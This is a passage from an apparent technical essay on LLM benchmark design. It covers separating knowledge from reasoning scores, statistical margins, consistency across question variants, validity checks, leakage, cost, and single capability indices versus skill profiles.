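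1.96 × √(0.592 × 0.408 / 400) = 4.8 points either way

Model A's two scores differ by 6.4 points. If the tester asked 400 questions closed-book and 400 different ones with the facts provided, the margin of error on that difference would be 6.7 points, so the test couldn't show that Model A was missing any of the facts.

Asking both versions of the same 400 questions can reduce the margin of error, because a question that is hard to reason through in one version tends to be hard in the other, and that shared difficulty cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. In the best case, Model A makes exactly the same reasoning errors in both versions, so the results differ only on the 26 or so questions where a missing fact was the sole problem, and the margin falls to 2.4 points. In the worst case, its reasoning errors in the two versions are unrelated, so nothing cancels and the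 margin stays at 6.7 points.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book score | 59.2% ± 4.8 | 59.0% ± 4.8 |
| Facts-supplied score | 65.6% ± 4.7 | 92.2% ± 2.6 |
| r | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| c, different questions in each version | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
| c, same questions, best case | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |

Model B gains little from the matching because most of the uncertainty about its c comes from which facts it lacks, and the facts-supplied version doesn't measure that.

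Repeating the questions averages out random slips. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, asking each one twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats cannot cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Repeats and matched questions work best together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers two models that each solve about half of a 164-problem coding test. If the analysis ignores that both took the same test, their scores must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

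Repeats don't add new questions, though. Asking four versions of 400 questions four times each produces 6,400 answers, but a margin of error that treats those answers as independent would be far too narrow. Miller found that on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a standard remedy, estimating the error by resampling whole questions along with all their paraphrases. Questions that rely on the same fact, such as Tokyo's time zone, should also be resampled as one group.

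### When the chances are not independent

The calculation of c assumes that a model's chance of knowing the facts is unrelated to its chance of reasoning correctly. Suppose instead that half the questions are on familiar topics, where the model always knows both facts and its reasoning is correct 90% of the time. The other half are on obscure topics, where it knows both facts 50% of the time and its reasoning is correct 50% of the time.

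| | Familiar | Obscure | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both facts | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Facts-supplied score | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Closed-book score | 90% | 25% | 57.5% |
| Closed-book / facts-supplied | 100% | 50% | 82% |

Combining the scores for all the questions gives an estimate that the model knows both facts 82% of the time, but the true figure is 75%. The model gets few obscure questions right in either version, so the facts it lacks there hardly affect the ratio. Calculating the ratio for each half and then averaging gives the right answer, so the tester should group questions by difficulty first.

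Another problem pushes the estimate down. Suppose Model A can state each time zone 95% of the time when asked directly but recalls it only 85% of the time while working on the full question. Its closed-book score falls to 47.4%, and the calculation gives c = 0.85. Comparing this with the 95% from the separate fact checks shows how often the model fails to recall a fact during the full question that it can state when asked directly. The two problems can cancel each other out, so close agreement between the estimates doesn't rule out either one.

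Reasoning errors can also cluster, as in the earlier example of a model that gets either every step right or every step wrong. If such a model scores 90% on four steps, r is 0.974, which predicts 81% on eight steps, but the model would still score 90%. To detect this, the benchmark needs questions of different lengths. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* treats independent errors as a constant rate of decay, so the logarithm of the facts-supplied score should fall in a straight line as steps are added. A curve would mean a single r can't describe the model.

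The position of an error can matter as well. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports experiments with errors planted in chains of thought. Swapping an arithmetic operator cut accuracy by about 70% early in the chain and about 81% at the last step, which the paper attributes to models often repairing early mistakes as they go. But planted miscalculations cut accuracy by 60% to 62% wherever they were. In any case, r measures how reliable a step is after the model has had a chance to correct it.

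### Consistency and errors of perception

A model's average score can hide how often it gives a different answer to the same question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each question six times and estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times.

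The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. On average, they got all sixteen answers right for only 86% of the groups. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did so for 92%.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon was right 96.8% of the time. If its misses were purely random, it would have gotten all sixteen questions right for about 59% of the groups (0.968¹⁶), but it did so for 86%, so its misses must cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model missed all six times, and half from questions that it missed only sometimes. Asking each question once can't distinguish the two kinds of miss, so a benchmark needs a separate score for consistency.

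Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability, because those models got at least one of the sixteen answers right for nearly every group of variants. This standard is very lenient, since a model can meet it by solving the easiest variant once. Variants can also differ a lot in difficulty. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. The four versions of the Tokyo question could also differ in difficulty, for example if the invented names are confusing.

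Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). These failures reflect neither missing knowledge nor faulty reasoning, and extra thinking did little to reduce them. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high thinking effort, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

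The 73% figure applies more to this test than to models in general, because over half the questions include a picture and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. A language model assigned the causes and no human annotators checked them, although a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases. A tester can isolate perception the same way as knowledge, by adding a version of the question that describes the picture in words.

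People may not be perfectly consistent on these questions either. Individual raters got 91% of the original questions right, below the best models' scores on a single try. The researchers didn't ask the raters the same question twice.

A benchmark also has to report the thinking setting, because it can change which model scores higher. At its highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra got all sixteen answers right for 92% of the groups, and Gemini 4 Neon for 86%. At low effort, Astra fell to 74% and Neon scored 87%. Counting refusals as reasoning errors can also understate a model's reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its score from 67% to 63% because a single refusal makes a whole group count as wrong.

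### Checking that the scores measure what they should

Kearns borrows the term "construct validity" from psychology to describe whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If this benchmark has construct validity, giving a model new facts should raise c and leave r unchanged.

The invented cities make this easy to test. The tester can train a copy of the model on their time zones, without any worked problems, and then ask the questions again. The score on questions that omit the time zones should rise from the guessing rate towards the score on questions that supply them, and that second score should not change. The model should be allowed to write out its steps, because Balesni and colleagues found that models couldn't combine newly learned facts without doing so.

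Showing that a score stayed the same takes a large test. Suppose the model's answers to the facts-supplied questions change on 6% of 400 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The score is the same, but the margin of error on the change is 2.4 points, so a real loss of two points could go unnoticed. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 2,300 questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes three useful safeguards. The tester decides in advance how large a change can be and still count as no change, checks that the method finds no difference when a model is tested against itself, and checks that it detects a known difference.

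The opposite check is harder. Training a model on worked problems with the facts supplied should raise r, but it may also improve recall, since thinking helps models retrieve facts they have stored. If a model missed a fact in every wording before this training, even with thinking on, it should still miss it afterward.

The scores should also predict performance on new tasks. If c and r measure something real, the values from questions with two facts and four steps should predict scores on questions of other shapes:

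| Closed-book question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts, four steps | 59% | 59% |
| Four facts, two steps | 66% | 39% |
| One fact, eight steps | 41% | 68% |

These differences between two models with the same original score are large, so the test doesn't need many questions. If real models didn't follow such predictions, the benchmark's assumptions about what a question requires or how the abilities combine would be wrong.

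A profile of separate scores can predict less than it appears to. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to list the skills that each question needs, and estimated the strength of 3,811 models on 100 skills. After they adjusted for each model's overall accuracy, its estimated strength on a skill correlated at 0.35 with its accuracy on new questions for that skill. The correlation was still 0.22 when they shuffled which new questions in each benchmark belonged to which skill, so much of the apparent information about a skill was information about the benchmark.

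The skill estimates also transferred unevenly to new benchmarks. Arda and colleagues left two benchmarks out of the fitting, then used the estimates to pick a model for each question in them. On a test of multi-step reasoning, the chosen models were right 47.0% of the time, about the same as always using the best model overall. On a test of following instructions, they were right 41.0% of the time, less often than a model picked at random. Validating only on new questions from the benchmarks used in the fitting would have missed this failure.

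### Saturation, leaks and cost

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks reach this point within years or even months. Model B already scores 92% on four-step questions with the facts supplied, and a model with r = 0.99 would score 96%. With 20 steps, the scores would be 67% and 82%. The tester can therefore keep the reasoning score useful by lengthening the questions, and the knowledge score by adding more obscure facts.

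Replacing easy questions makes old and new scores hard to compare. When Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, most models' scores fell even though the models hadn't changed. Keeping some questions the same in every edition would let the tester put old and new scores on a common scale.

Leaked questions are a bigger problem for the knowledge score than for the reasoning score. For reasoning questions about invented cities, the tester can generate new cities and numbers for every test, so a model can't memorise the answers. Real facts don't change, so a model trained on the knowledge questions will learn those facts without learning the rest of the domain. The usual defence is to keep some questions private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept 432 back. Artificial Analysis found that 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on its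 public questions than on its private ones, so there is no sign that developers have trained on the public ones. This comparison can't detect leaks that affect both sets.

The full design needs 9,600 answers. Asking 400 questions in four versions, four times each, takes 6,400, and checking 800 facts in four wordings takes another 3,200. Gemini 4 Carbon used an average of 6,616 thinking tokens per question on *Humanity's First Exam* at high effort and 29 at low effort. At those rates, the full design would take about 64 million thinking tokens at high effort and 0.3 million at low effort, so adding a low-effort run would increase the total by less than 1%.

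Choosing questions adaptively can further reduce the number needed. Arda and colleagues had a program pick each question based on a model's earlier answers, favouring questions the model had about an even chance of getting right. Twenty questions chosen this way predicted a model's benchmark scores as well as 100 random ones. The method worked much less well for estimating a skill profile, where even after 100 adaptive questions the estimates correlated at only 0.53 with those from over 7,000 answers. Estimating c and r will therefore probably take more questions than estimating an overall score.

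### One number or a profile

Many people want a single number for a model's ability, and there is a good case for one. Epoch's index gives each model one capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope (how sharply scores rise with capability), so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues developed the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks with only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and chose it mainly for simplicity.

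The index also predicts models' time horizons, which measure how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. It explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. As with the correlations between benchmarks, though, some of this agreement comes from comparing models of different ages.

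Separate ability scores don't always improve prediction. Kearns compared two ways of extracting several abilities from BBH scores by predicting scores on tasks left out of the analysis. The method with more interpretable abilities had a smaller average error, 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was well within chance. Estimating separate scores also takes a lot of data. The four-axis version of Epoch's index predicted missing scores far better than a one-axis version did, but *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) reports that a three-axis version kept settling on two different solutions, despite the extra assumptions.

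The main argument for a profile is that a single score is no use for a decision that depends on the kind of question. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its field. Arda and colleagues tested the practical value of profiles by choosing a model for each of 1,905 questions. The chosen models answered 65.7% of the questions correctly when picked by skill profile, and 61.1% when picked by a single ability score.

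They also report that on 723 of these questions, the best model overall was wrong but at least one model with at most 13 billion parameters was right. The best model missed about 732 questions, so for nearly every question it missed, at least one small model was right. Luck alone might produce this result with thousands of models to choose from. The 4.6-point gain is stronger evidence because the method had to choose the model before seeing the answers.

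Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark difficulties from the general index and recalculates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. This separates scores by field rather than by ability, so a mathematics score would still depend on both knowing a theorem and using it correctly.

The argument from sparse data applies to scores collected from other people's tests, but in a purpose-built benchmark every model answers every version of every question, so two scores per model are easy to estimate. A single index would rank Models A and B equally on the Tokyo questions, although a hospital that supplies its own guidelines should choose B and one that relies on the model's memory for many facts should choose A. The index's one practical advantage is that it can place older models from their published scores even after developers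 have withdrawn them.
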